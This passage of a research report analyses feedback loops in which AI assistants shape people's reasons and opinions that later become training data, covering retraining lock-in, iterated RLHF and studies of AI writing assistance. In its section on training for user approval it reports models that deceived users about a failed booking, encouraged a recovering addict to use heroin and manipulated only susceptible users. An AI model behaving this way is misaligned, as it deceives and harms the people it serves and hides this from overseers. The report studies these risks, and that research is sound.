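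The return to 20% also depends on the formula's assumption that people drop reasons the assistant doesn't mention. Suppose they never do, and that a share k of those who lack the reason adopt it when the assistant offers it. Then r = b + (1 − b)ka, and copying settles at 33% if half adopt it (k = 0.5) and at 71% if k = 0.9. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, in which a coin's bias moves towards whatever the model predicts. If the original bias is μ, retraining settles on μ/(1 − ε), which exaggerates it. So a developer can't conclude from convergence alone that the model has returned to what people thought before.

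### When people's views change for good

Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the distribution map stays fixed, so deploying the same model twice must produce the same data. Lasting influence breaks this assumption, because the first deployment has already changed the people the second one reaches.

Suppose that in each round the unaided share b moves a tenth of the way towards the supply rate a: b(t+1) = b(t) + 0.1(a(t) − b(t)). The unaided share now means the share of people who would cite the reason without further conversations. The assistant still copies the observed share. Starting from a = 0.7 and b = 0.2, a and b converge to about 0.28 for k = 0.5 and to 0.45 for k = 0.9.

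If s is the rate of the lasting shift, here 0.1, both numbers end at

(s·a₀ + (1 − k)·b₀) / (s + 1 − k)

where a₀ and b₀ are the starting values. This is a weighted average of what the first assistant offered and what people first thought. At k = 0.9 the two weights are equal, so an arbitrary choice in the first assistant counts for as much in the end as the public's original views.

The final data would not reveal this. The assistant offers the reason in 45% of conversations, 45% of people cite it, and 45% would still cite it if they stopped using AI. A comparison group without AI would expose the error in the earlier case, but here it would also show 45% unless its members had never used the assistant. Whether the shift counts as an error depends on the target. If it came about the way Ines's change of mind did, a developer who wants informed reasons should keep it.

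If people's answers follow the current assistant just as closely, faster retraining helps here because it corrects the assistant before it has changed many minds. When rounds are ten times shorter, so that people move only a hundredth of the way in each one, the result at k = 0.9 is about 25% instead of 45%.

### When training favours the commoner reason

So far the assistant has copied the proportions in the data, but developers often train it to favor the majority more strongly, for example by giving the answer that most people would approve of. Squaring the odds is a simple way to represent this. If 60% of people cite equal chances, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Squaring them gives 2.25 to 1, so the next assistant offers the reason in 69% of conversations. A developer would get the same result by collecting two answers to each question and keeping only the cases where they agree, which may look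 like ordinary quality control.

With k = 0.8, b = 0.2 and no lasting shift, an assistant that starts by offering equal chances as a reason in 75% of conversations ends up offering it in about 93%, and 78% of people then cite it. An assistant that starts at 70% ends at about 0.2%, and only 4% of people then cite it. The public is the same in both cases, and a fifth of people would cite the reason without AI.

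The dividing line is at about 72%. Near it, a chance difference of one or two percentage points in one round's answers could determine which outcome the process reaches. Both outcomes are cases of *lock-in*, in which one set of beliefs or reasons dominates and persists against contrary evidence. Here, the contrary evidence is people's own views, which enter the data in every round but are too weak to move the assistant. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, lock-in instead arises from people and models updating on each other's beliefs.

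Squaring the odds can double the effect of a small change in the observed share, so retraining is certain to converge to a single outcome only when k is below 0.5. That outcome can still be wrong. At k = 0.4, every starting point leads to an assistant that gives equal chances as a reason in about 2% of conversations. Even with this moderate influence, training that favours common reasons nearly eliminates a minority reason.

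### Why the optimal model is no cure

In the hospital example, a developer who knows all this would make things worse by minimising performative risk directly to account for the model's influence.

At k = 0.5, the observed share is r = 0.1 + 0.5a. The expected squared error, which is twice the performative risk, is r(1 − a)² + (1 − r)a². Substituting for r gives 0.10 + 0.3a. This is lowest at a = 0, so the optimal assistant never mentions equal chances, and the share of people who cite it falls to 10%, half the unaided share. Its squared error is 0.10. The stable assistant offers the reason in 20% of conversations and leaves the share of people who cite it unchanged, with a squared error of 0.16.

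The optimal assistant predicts better because it has made people more predictable. It is easier to guess whether someone will cite a reason when 10% of people do than when 20% do. The same incentive led the system to convert Bob to conspiracy theories, except that here the system gains by removing a reason.

With weaker influence, the best supply rate is less extreme, and at k = 0.2 it is 10%. With k above 0.5, it is always 0% or 100%, because the risk curve bends downwards and so is lowest at one end. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the curve can bend downwards even when retraining converges. They also show that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how much the loss can differ between data points. In the hospital example L is ½, so the bound equals k. At k = 0.5 the bound allows a difference of 50 percentage points, and the actual difference is 20.

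The best supply rate depends on what the developer scores. The squared error above compares the assistant with each person's answer. If the developer scored only the difference between the supply rate and the observed share, the best supply rate would be 20% for any k below 1, although at high k other rates would score almost as well.

The optimum is also hard to find. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that retraining a model once is enough to check whether it is stable, but confirming that it is optimal requires comparing it with every other possible model. Many methods avoid this comparison by assuming a particular form for people's response, as the formula for r does, and estimating its constants from data.

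*Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (Du, Xie and Dong, 2026) avoids that assumption. Its method collects data under the current model and uses them to estimate how well nearby models would fit people as they are now. It then deploys slightly altered versions of the model, one for each adjustable number, to measure how people's responses change. It combines the two estimates, tries a small step, and checks whether the risk fell by roughly the predicted amount. If so, it keeps the new model and can take a larger step next time; otherwise, it returns to the previous model and takes a smaller step.

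In the hospital example, this method would move the supply rate away from its stable value of 20%. At that rate, no other assistant fits people better as they are, but trial deployments would show that offering the reason less often lowers the error, entirely because people would answer differently. The method would therefore keep lowering the rate until it reached zero. In general, Du and colleagues guarantee only that the method reaches a point where the risk is nearly flat, which may not be the optimum. The method also requires a trial deployment for each adjustable number, so it is impractical for a language model with billions of them, though a developer could apply it to a few settings.

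### When users select what the model learns

In the examples so far, people answer a question and the developer trains on the answers. Users can also shape training by choosing among a model's outputs, for instance when they rate, edit or repost them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which users choose what the next model learns from while the model's output changes what they prefer.

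Their model has a finite set of items, which could be kinds of image or, in this report, reasons. A list of features φ(x) describes each item x, and a preference vector w describes what users like. An item's reward is the inner product ⟨w, φ(x)⟩, which is higher the better the item's features match the preferences. Each round has three steps.

1. The current model, which produces item x with probability p(x), shows a user K candidates. The user picks one with probability proportional to e^(τ × reward). A higher τ means that users follow their preferences more strictly.
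2. The developer trains the next model on a mixture. A fraction η consists of the items users picked, and the rest is *reference data*, which come from outside the loop, such as answers that people gave before they used assistants.
3. Preferences move a fraction s of the way towards the average features of the new model's output.

Wei and colleagues prove that without reference data (η = 1), every item has an equilibrium in which the model produces only that item and users' preferences match it exactly. A mixture can last only if users like everything in it equally. Otherwise each round of retraining gives the preferred items a larger share, and the advantage compounds.

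They also prove that a model already close enough to one of these equilibria will reach it, as long as no other item has the same features. The theorem requires a very close start. If the items have no features in common, one item must make up more than seven-eighths of the model's output from the start, with preferences already near it. When two items have the same features, users can't tell them apart, and any mixture of the two can last. Two wordings of the equal-chances argument would be such a pair. The loop could settle on that argument but keep both wordings in any proportion, so varied phrasing doesn't show that several reasons have survived.

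With enough reference data, there is exactly one equilibrium, and the loop reaches it from every starting point. This holds if η(L_p + 2L_w) is below 1, where η is the share of training data that comes from users' choices. L_p and L_w are limits on how strongly the selected items depend on the current model and on preferences. Both grow very quickly with τ: L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ). Even when τ is near zero and users choose almost at random, the condition requires η to be less than a sixth. At τ = 5, the value in the experiments, it limits η to about one item in ten billion.

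The experiments therefore fall far outside the conditions the theorem covers, but they support its general conclusion. The main experiment used an image model that could produce ten kinds of picture. In each of 20 rounds, the model generated 10,000 images, simulated users selected 5,000, and the researchers trained the model further. With no reference data and users who initially liked only airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. With users who liked only cats, cats came to dominate. When 90% of the training data were real images in equal proportions, both runs stayed close to an even mixture. With half real data, airplanes levelled off at around 50%. A small language model, GPT-2, behaved similarly on news text, and after ten rounds over 90% of its output was about sport.

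These results are better evidence about selection than about changing preferences. The users were simulated, and their preferences moved by only 1% of the gap per round, so after 20 rounds they were still over 80% what they had been. Airplanes took over mainly because users already wanted them. When preferences moved faster, at 30% per round, airplanes took over more slowly, because the varied early output diluted the users' taste for them.

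The same idea works in the hospital example. Suppose some of each round's training data come from reference answers in which 20% of people cite equal chances. When the assistant copies proportions, any fixed amount of such data brings the supply rate back to 20%, even at k = 1. The reference data also reverse an otherwise lasting shift in people's views, because the assistant keeps influencing them. This helps if the shift was an error, but if people changed their minds for good reasons, as Ines did, outdated reference data would slowly undo that change.

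When training squares the odds, getting a single equilibrium is much easier than getting the correct one. The results below use k = 0.8 and b = 0.2, and apply the squaring only to the users' answers.

| Reference data in each round | Supply rate settles at | People citing the reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% or 0.2%, depending on the start | 78% or 4% |
| 5% | 1.3% | 5% |
| 50% | 11% | 13% |
| 90% | 18.5% | 19% |

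With 5% reference data, the starting point no longer affects the result, but the reason almost disappears. A developer who ran the loop from several starting points and got the same answer would be wrong to treat the agreement as confirmation.

Wei and colleagues show how to choose reference data so that particular items keep a minimum share at the lowest cost. Their method assumes the worst case, in which users' selections contribute as little as possible to the protected items and the reference data must make up the difference. If 33% of the training data are reference data and the developer wants at least 8% frogs, about 24% of the reference data should show frogs, because 0.33 × 0.24 ≈ 0.08. Finding the cheapest mixture for a given η is a standard optimisation problem, so the method solves it for a range of values and picks the cheapest result.

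In a test with four protected kinds of image, the method kept all four above 8% after 20 rounds, at a cost of about 44,000 units. An even mixture that made up half the data cost 41,000 but left all four below 8%, while one that made up 80% met the target at a cost of 65,600. The method was less successful with GPT-2. News about world affairs reached 14%, short of the 15% target, even though the researchers had raised the target used in the calculation to allow for the model's imperfect learning. A further difficulty with reasons is that the developer has to know in advance which ones deserve protection, and may never have heard of one that the loop has already removed.

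### Repeated preference training

Developers create a similar loop when they repeat reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with fresh comparisons of the latest assistant's answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) observe in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that this is performative prediction with the reward model as θ. A reward model determines which answers the assistant learns to give, and those answers become the data for the next reward model. A reward model would be stable if retraining left it unchanged after the assistant had been trained to score as highly as possible on it.

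The convergence theorem doesn't apply in general, because a small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the assistant. When two answers score almost equally, a tiny adjustment can switch the assistant from always giving one to always giving the other. The data are then too sensitive to the model for the condition ε < γ/β to hold.

Over four rounds, Wolf and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and measured how much higher the assistant scored on its own, smaller reward model than with the judge. The gap narrowed with each round but never closed, and improvements were small after the third. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds together worked best. Because the judge never changed, the experiment covers errors in the reward model but not any influence on people.

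Pooling the rounds works best for correcting a reward model, but it can slow the correction of restated reasons when people do pick up reasons from the assistant. In the hospital example with k = 0.5, an assistant that copies only the latest answers comes within five points of the unaided share after four rounds. One that copies the average of all rounds so far takes 32 rounds, because the most heavily influenced answers stay in the data. Including answers from before the assistant in the pool avoids this delay.

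Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, find a different fault in the loop. Standard training treats the reward model as fixed, so it ignores how the assistant's answers affect the next reward model. They show that the assistant can then settle on poor answers that the reward model overrates, and that retraining on feedback about those answers can reinforce the mistake. In their tests on a language model with about a billion parameters, adding the missing effect to the assistant's training as a penalty prevented this collapse.

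This result differs from the hospital example, where taking the model's influence into account made the assistant suppress a reason. Gauthier and colleagues assume that people's true preferences stay fixed and only the reward model's estimate of them can go wrong, so anticipating the influence helps the assistant avoid exploiting errors. When the assistant can change the people themselves, anticipating its influence gives it a reason to change them.

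Data from a working product suggest that people's comparisons differ from round to round. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat system whose developers kept retraining its preference model on new batches of comparisons. Models trained on earlier batches predicted later ones with only about 50 to 60% accuracy, when random guessing between two answers would give 50%. The developers conclude that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences. The system's influence on users could explain this, but so could differences in users or topics.

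### Training for users' approval

The incentive to change people becomes stronger when developers train directly on approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), using simulated users who gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In each round, they collected conversations with the current model, then trained it towards the best-rated ones and away from the worst-rated. The next round used the updated model. The conversations covered emotional support, bookings, advice on risky actions and political questions.

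The models learned to manipulate and deceive. One told a chef with a history of heroin addiction that a small dose before an important evening was a great idea. Another said it had booked a restaurant even though the booking system had returned an error. When only 2% of the simulated users responded well to this behaviour, models learned to recognise those users from the conversation and targeted them, while behaving properly with everyone else.

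Averages can hide this kind of targeting. Suppose 2% of people adopt any reason the assistant gives them, and the other 98% ignore it. If the assistant offers equal chances to all of the 2%, the observed share rises from 20% to just under 22%. A developer who estimates one k for the whole population will conclude that the assistant has negligible influence, although it fully determines which reasons the 2% adopt.

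Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Mixing safety data into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the models' scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

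These experiments used language models as the users and approval as the reward, so they don't establish how often real users would respond this way or whether an assistant would learn to plant reasons. They do show that a model can discover whom to influence without being instructed to. Later theoretical work addresses parts of the problem. The correction by Gauthier and colleagues deals with a reward model that the assistant can mislead, and the analysis by Wei and colleagues deals with preferences that drift towards a model's output. Neither covers an assistant that treats susceptible users differently from the rest, because both describe people by a single set of preferences.

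## How strongly AI-supplied reasons carry over into what people say

Whether retraining corrects the first assistant's influence or preserves it depends largely on the influence weight k, and the values of k used so far were only illustrative. Recent experiments give some idea of its real values, although most measured close proxies for restated reasons: the strength of an opinion, the topics of an essay, an attitude on a scale or a choice in a moral dilemma.

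The formula for r shows what an experiment would have to record. Suppose chance decides which of two assistants each person uses, and the assistants offer equal chances at different rates, a₁ and a₂. Subtracting one group's observed share from the other's removes the unaided share, which leaves

k = (r₁ − r₂) / (a₁ − a₂)

If one assistant offers a reason in 70% of conversations and another offers it in 10%, and 45% and 15% of their users then cite it, k is the difference in citing divided by the difference in offering, or 30/60 = 0.5. Researchers can estimate k by varying how often people meet a reason and counting how many go on to give it, but not if everyone meets the same argument. Estimating k in a live system is harder because nobody randomly assigns how often assistants offer the reason.

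### Wording

An AI that rephrases a person's reason can change how strongly it comes across, even though borrowed wording looks like the least harmful kind of restatement because the person already held the reason. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, gave language models people's posts on contested topics and asked for improved versions that kept the original voice and meaning. They scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with posts that people had labelled by stance. One of Google's models, gemma-3-12b-it, shifted the opinion on every topic in this test, towards "in favour" on all of them except atheism. The researchers left out rewrites that switched sides, since few users would publish those, so the shift occurred in posts that a user might well accept as faithful.

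The models' own opinions explain only part of this. When the researchers asked each model for a statement on a topic, its answer correlated moderately with the direction of its edits (r = 0.41). On atheism, however, the models wrote favourable statements but tended to make people's posts less favourable. A developer therefore can't reliably predict which way an editing tool will shift people's posts by asking the model for its view. The direction can also depend on a single instruction. In X's "Explain this post" feature, the researchers found that the context the model Grok adds to users' posts agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice ones. They traced the difference to one guideline that X gives the model.

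Small shifts can grow as people read each other's AI-edited posts. In the simplest version of Tsirtsis and colleagues' mathematical model, the AI changes an opinion x to mx + (1 − m)ν, where m is the weight of the original and ν is the one opinion that the AI leaves unchanged. This has the same form as (1 − k)b + ka, with 1 − m in place of k. In an invented example, everyone starts at 0.5, the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 0.8, and people give 20% weight to their starting opinion and 80% to the posts they read. The first edit moves a post by only 0.03. But readers adjust to the edited posts, and the AI then edits what they write next, so the average opinion settles at about 0.59, a shift almost three times as large as the first edit. Simulations on data from real social networks also showed amplification.

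The rewriting tests involved no human participants, so they don't show whether users would accept such edits. Most participants accepted the AI's text in a British experiment reported in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). The 1,501 adults each gave their views on political proposals as a rating from 0 to 100, a list of at least two reasons and a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the original paragraph, and the participant edited it as needed to reflect their opinion. Participants changed the AI's paragraph 23% of the time, mostly in minor ways, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases.

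About 10,000 other people, who did not know AI was involved, read both versions. The AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, out of 100. They also made writers seem more alike, partly because the AI changed weak paragraphs more than strong ones. A developer who collected the AI versions would overestimate how strongly people hold their reasons and underestimate how much they differ.

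The most useful condition for studying restated reasons is the one in which the AI received only the rating, such as 80, and had to supply all the reasons itself. A majority of writers still preferred its paragraph. They were approving reasons they had not given to the AI, as well as its wording. The study did not report how many of those reasons were already in the writer's own list, so some may have been the writer's own. Nothing important depended on the paragraph, and people might edit more carefully when their job or reputation depends on it.

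In a follow-up, instructing the AI to preserve the writer's stance reduced the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be chance. Generating several versions and choosing the one predicted to be closest to the writer's stance reduced it to 3.4, but the share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%. Training an assistant on users' approval would therefore tend to bring the exaggeration back.

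### Considerations brought to mind

An assistant can also lead people to mention a point they would otherwise have left out. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied this using logs from an earlier experiment in which 1,291 people wrote short essays on whether social media is good for society. Of these, 462 wrote alone, 423 used an assistant that favoured social media and 406 used one that criticised it. The assistants ran on a version of GPT-3, a model several generations old. Whenever the writer paused for about two seconds, the assistant suggested a continuation, which the writer could accept, ignore or edit. The researchers used a language model to sort the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as addiction, loneliness and contact with friends.

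Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the essay mentioned it by 3.97, or by 1.65 when the researchers counted only text that writers had produced themselves. If 20% of people would mention a topic without a suggestion, these figures imply that about 50% would mention it after seeing one, or about 29% when counting only text they produced themselves.

The second figure matters more here. The first includes sentences that writers accepted from the assistant, about 31% of the average essay, which a developer could remove by logging the assistant's output. The second covers the text that would remain, which people wrote themselves on a topic that an AI had raised. In a training set, that text would count as human evidence.

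The researchers also interviewed 19 other people, who wrote with the same kind of assistant and then watched a replay of their session. One said that misinformation and hate speech would not have occurred to them without the suggestions. Another had intended to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted the suggested criticisms because they "weren't wrong". A third already agreed with the critical assistant, but said that without it they would probably have given a different reason why social media is harmful. The suggestions seem to have changed this person's reason but not their opinion.

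When writers edited a suggestion, they often changed the phrasing and kept the point. "It's the same ideas, but just written differently," one of them said. Participants still generally felt in control because they could reject or change anything they disagreed with, but they couldn't control which ideas the assistant offered.

The odds ratios are associations, and they may partly reflect the writer's influence on the suggestions. The assistant continues what the writer has begun, so a person who starts a sentence about loneliness is more likely to see a suggestion about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues say that their work is not strictly causal. However, a writer who accepts a sentence about loneliness has less need to write one, so the figure for self-written text may miss people who would repeat the point later.

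Firmer evidence comes from an experiment that randomly assigned people a critical or a favourable assistant. Those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone. This gives some support to the assumption in the formula for r that people leave out reasons the assistant doesn't offer, at least while they are using it.

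Topics are only a rough substitute for reasons. "Mental health" could cover both the claim that social media makes teenagers anxious and the claim that it helps them find support. Two interviewees wrote about a suggested point to argue against it, which a count of topics would record as carry-over. The researchers also made the assistants openly one-sided so that any influence would be easy to see, and an assistant that offers points from both sides might have a different effect. Finally, people wrote these essays with the suggestions in front of them, whereas the user in the hospital example restates the reason some weeks after the conversation.

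### Changed convictions

A person can write about addiction because an assistant mentioned it, without changing their mind. To test whether people's attitudes also change, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) surveyed them after a similar writing task in two experiments with 2,582 participants, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 participants wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, some had an assistant that suggested phrases in favour of testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, the attitudes of people who used the assistant were almost half a point closer to its position than those of people who wrote alone.

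The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the autocomplete assistant, so part of the influence seems to come from writing with an argument, not just reading it. An ordinary chat reply may change minds less than autocomplete because the user mostly reads it, but a chat also lets the user ask questions and get answers to objections.

About 30% of the people given the assistant accepted none of its words, and their attitudes shifted as well. This suggests that removing accepted text from a data set would not remove the assistant's influence, although these people were not a random sample, since they had chosen not to accept anything.

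In the second experiment, the researchers measured the attitudes of 1,097 people some weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a biased assistant moved from their earlier position towards the assistant's, while those who wrote alone did not. Most participants disagreed that the assistant had influenced them. Roughly three-quarters of those who used the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

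In an example from the same article, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The suggestion gives a complete reason, but the survey asked only for people's position on the issue. Someone could adopt the constitutional argument without changing their position, or change their position and later defend it on other grounds. The attitude shift therefore shows that assistants can change what people believe, but it doesn't show how many people would repeat the assistant's reason. The experiments also measured only short-term effects.

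Warnings made no difference in the second experiment, whether people received them before or after writing. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, a notice that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme also had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it.

Other research has found that warnings can reduce an AI's influence. In a survey experiment in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans each talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, which it tried to correct. Without a warning, their agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. These people also wrote more and argued more. *Warning people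 about the risk of AI error* likewise reports that warnings about error reduce how much people adopt an AI's bias.

The warning about ChatGPT may have been more effective because ChatGPT was openly arguing with people, so they could argue back, whereas autocomplete offers a few words at a time and leaves the writer to finish the thought. The ChatGPT warning also gave people a partisan motive to resist. Even so, almost three-quarters of ChatGPT's persuasive effect remained. Because the AI was arguing for the consensus view among economists, people who resisted were more likely to keep a misconception. A developer who warned participants in this way might therefore lose good reasons along with bad ones.

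The best evidence on how long a change lasts comes from research on moral dilemmas. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two assistants on GPT-4o for *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. One argued from deontological principles, which judge an action by moral rules, and the other from utilitarian principles, which judge it by its effect on overall well-being. In the longitudinal study, 124 people answered 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the assistants before answering it again, and two weeks after that they answered all 20 alone again.

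Half the dilemmas described a harmful act that would bring a greater benefit, so the two principles conflicted. In the other half, a similar act had too little benefit to be justified under either principle. The researchers could compare a person's answers to the two kinds of dilemma to estimate separately how much that person objected to causing harm and how much weight that person gave to outcomes.

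| Assistant and the inclination it argued for | Before | After the discussion | Two weeks later | Share of the shift that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 72% |
| Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 81% |

Both shifts were large, about one standard deviation of the scores before the discussion. Neither assistant significantly changed the other inclination in this study. The study had no group without an assistant, but practice with the dilemmas can't easily explain why people moved in different directions depending on the assistant they used. A more serious problem is that participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have repeated an answer they remembered without accepting the principle behind it.

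By the first section's definition, a changed conviction must last and carry over to new cases. Lyu and colleagues tested carry-over in another experiment, with 274 Americans and a control group that answered the dilemmas without an assistant. Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies they had not discussed, on subjects such as vaccination, abortion and surveillance. The deontological assistant strengthened people's deontological inclination, and the researchers estimate that this lowered agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11. The largest estimated effect on agreement was about half a point on a seven-point scale.

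The utilitarian assistant strengthened the utilitarian inclination, the one that lasted better, but this had no significant effect on people's views about any of the new policy questions. Lyu and colleagues had expected this, because two people who both care about outcomes can still disagree about what a policy's outcomes will be. No group took both tests, so it is unknown whether the effect on policy views would have lasted two weeks.

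A single argument from an AI can also reverse a person's moral judgment. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 about two trolley dilemmas. Both involved killing one person to save five, either by pulling a switch or by pushing a man off a footbridge. Each participant then read aloud an argument by ChatGPT against their answer and answered again. Across both age groups, 32% reversed their judgment in the switch case and 37% in the footbridge case.

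The reversal rates were 39% and 41% among older people and 23% and 32% among younger people, but the age difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Older people moved significantly further along the scale in the switch case, however. Familiarity with the technology could explain some of this, since 12% of the older group had used a language model before, compared with 84% of the younger group. Yet across the whole sample, neither experience with such models nor trust in AI predicted who would reverse their judgment. In both dilemmas, people who had found the original judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it.

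The reversal rates can't be attributed to AI in particular, because no one read a human-written argument for comparison. There was also no group that answered twice without reading an argument. Moving from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate", one step on a six-point scale, counted as a reversal, and some people might have done that without reading anything.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* includes a similar comparison for a much simpler task. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces was more sad or more happy, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. They changed 32.7% of their answers when the AI disagreed with them and only 0.3% when it agreed. Spontaneous changes were therefore very rare, although people may waver more over a moral dilemma.

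### What the results imply about k

Only some of these studies report the data needed to calculate k. The values below are rough calculations from the published results, and the researchers did not estimate k.

| Study | Measure | Value of k |
|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | Preference for a paragraph with AI-supplied reasons | Around 0.5 or more, for text that people approve |
| Bhat and colleagues | Whether a topic appears in an essay | At most 0.33 for all text and 0.12 for self-written text |
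| *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* | Changed answers about faces | About 0.32, for verdicts only |
| Lyu and colleagues | Choices in dilemmas | None published, but the data could give one for choices |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Attitudes on a five-point scale | None, because the survey did not count reasons |
| Tamura and colleagues | Reversed judgments | None, because everyone read an opposing argument |
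| Tsirtsis and colleagues | Opinions in rewritten posts | None, because no people took part |

The first value assumes that people would submit the paragraph they preferred. If they did, more than half of the paragraphs submitted when the AI had only a rating to work from would contain the AI's reasons, except any the writer had edited out.

For the essays, k is the share of people who mention a topic after seeing a suggestion about it, minus the share who mention it without having seen one. Whatever the second share is, k can be at most 12 percentage points with an odds ratio of 1.65, and at most 33 with one of 3.97. These limits assume that the suggestions cause the whole association and that the odds ratio is the same for every topic.

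Bhat and colleagues also report two slopes that look more like k. When a topic's share of the suggestions was one percentage point higher, its share of the final text was 0.64 points higher and its share of the self-written text was 0.24 points higher. But these slopes measure amounts of text, not numbers of people. They also compare different topics, so a topic popular with both people and language models would raise the slope even if the assistant influenced nobody. Comparing the same topic between the two assistants would avoid this problem, and the logs contain the data to do it.

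k therefore seems to depend heavily on how a statement reaches the developer. Text that people draft with an AI and then approve may mostly contain the AI's reasons, but text they write themselves shows much less influence after a single short session. At k = 0.12, an assistant that copied people's answers in the hospital example would come within five points of the unaided share after two rounds.

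But people use assistants more than once. Suppose users meet the same argument in ten conversations, and each conversation persuades 12% of those who have not yet adopted it. If nobody forgot the argument, 72% would have adopted it by the end. The true figure is probably lower, since people who reject an argument once may well reject it again, and some of the effect fades, as it did within two weeks in the dilemma study. None of these experiments followed people through months of ordinary use.

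A single average could also understate how strongly AI-supplied reasons carry over on difficult questions. In the trolley dilemmas, people were more likely to reverse a judgment they had found difficult. People may rely most on an assistant's reasons when a question is difficult, such as who should get a scarce hospital bed, and those are the questions on which developers have the most to learn from people's reasons.

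## Tracing where an individual reason came from

The influence weight k describes a group of people. When one writer argues that nobody should have better odds than the person in the next bed, a developer may want to know whether that writer got the point from an assistant. Evidence could come from the writer's memory, clues in the text, or a log of an earlier conversation.

### Asking the person

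People's memory is worst in the case that matters most here. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026), 184 people suggested solutions to practical problems such as plastic waste in the oceans. Each listed 40 ideas of a few words, half of them with a chatbot, and then wrote a sentence about each, again with the chatbot half the time. About a week later, they saw their sentences mixed with 20 they had not written. For each sentence they remembered, they said whether the idea and the sentence were their own or came with AI support.

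| Source of idea | Source of sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence | Confidence about the idea (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85 |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80 |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 79 |

Restating an AI's reason is like writing one's own sentence to express an AI's idea. Participants who did this credited themselves with the idea 62% of the time, so they identified its source less accurately than chance. They may have remembered writing the sentence and concluded that the idea was theirs too. Their confidence would not have revealed the mistakes, because participants who were right about the source of these ideas were no more confident than those who were wrong.

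In the hospital example with k = 0.5, 350 of the 450 users who cite equal chances do so because their conversation contained the argument, and the other 100 answer as they would have without AI. If they remember as well as the participants did, 132 of the 350 will name the assistant and 218 will say they thought of the point themselves. Of the other 100, about 92 will say they thought of it themselves and 8 will wrongly credit an AI. If a developer drops everyone who names an assistant, 310 answers will remain. The assistant supplied the reason in 70% of these, compared with 78% of the original 450.

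When people do name an assistant, their answer is much more informative, since 132 of those 140 people are right. So asking is worthwhile, as long as the developer doesn't treat "I thought of it myself" as proof.

People might remember the source of an idea better or worse in ordinary use than in the experiment. Participants who used the chatbot for an idea had to paste its words into the form, and someone who argues with an assistant about a moral question may remember the exchange better than they did. But a developer may ask after several months instead of one week. A participant who had steered the chatbot towards an idea might also reasonably have called it their own.

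A developer could instead ask people why they hold a view and look for signs of its origin in their explanations. Experiments on *choice blindness*, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice, give reason for caution. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes the original 2005 experiment, in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while looking at the picture again. The researchers sometimes secretly showed them the face they had rejected. Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made.

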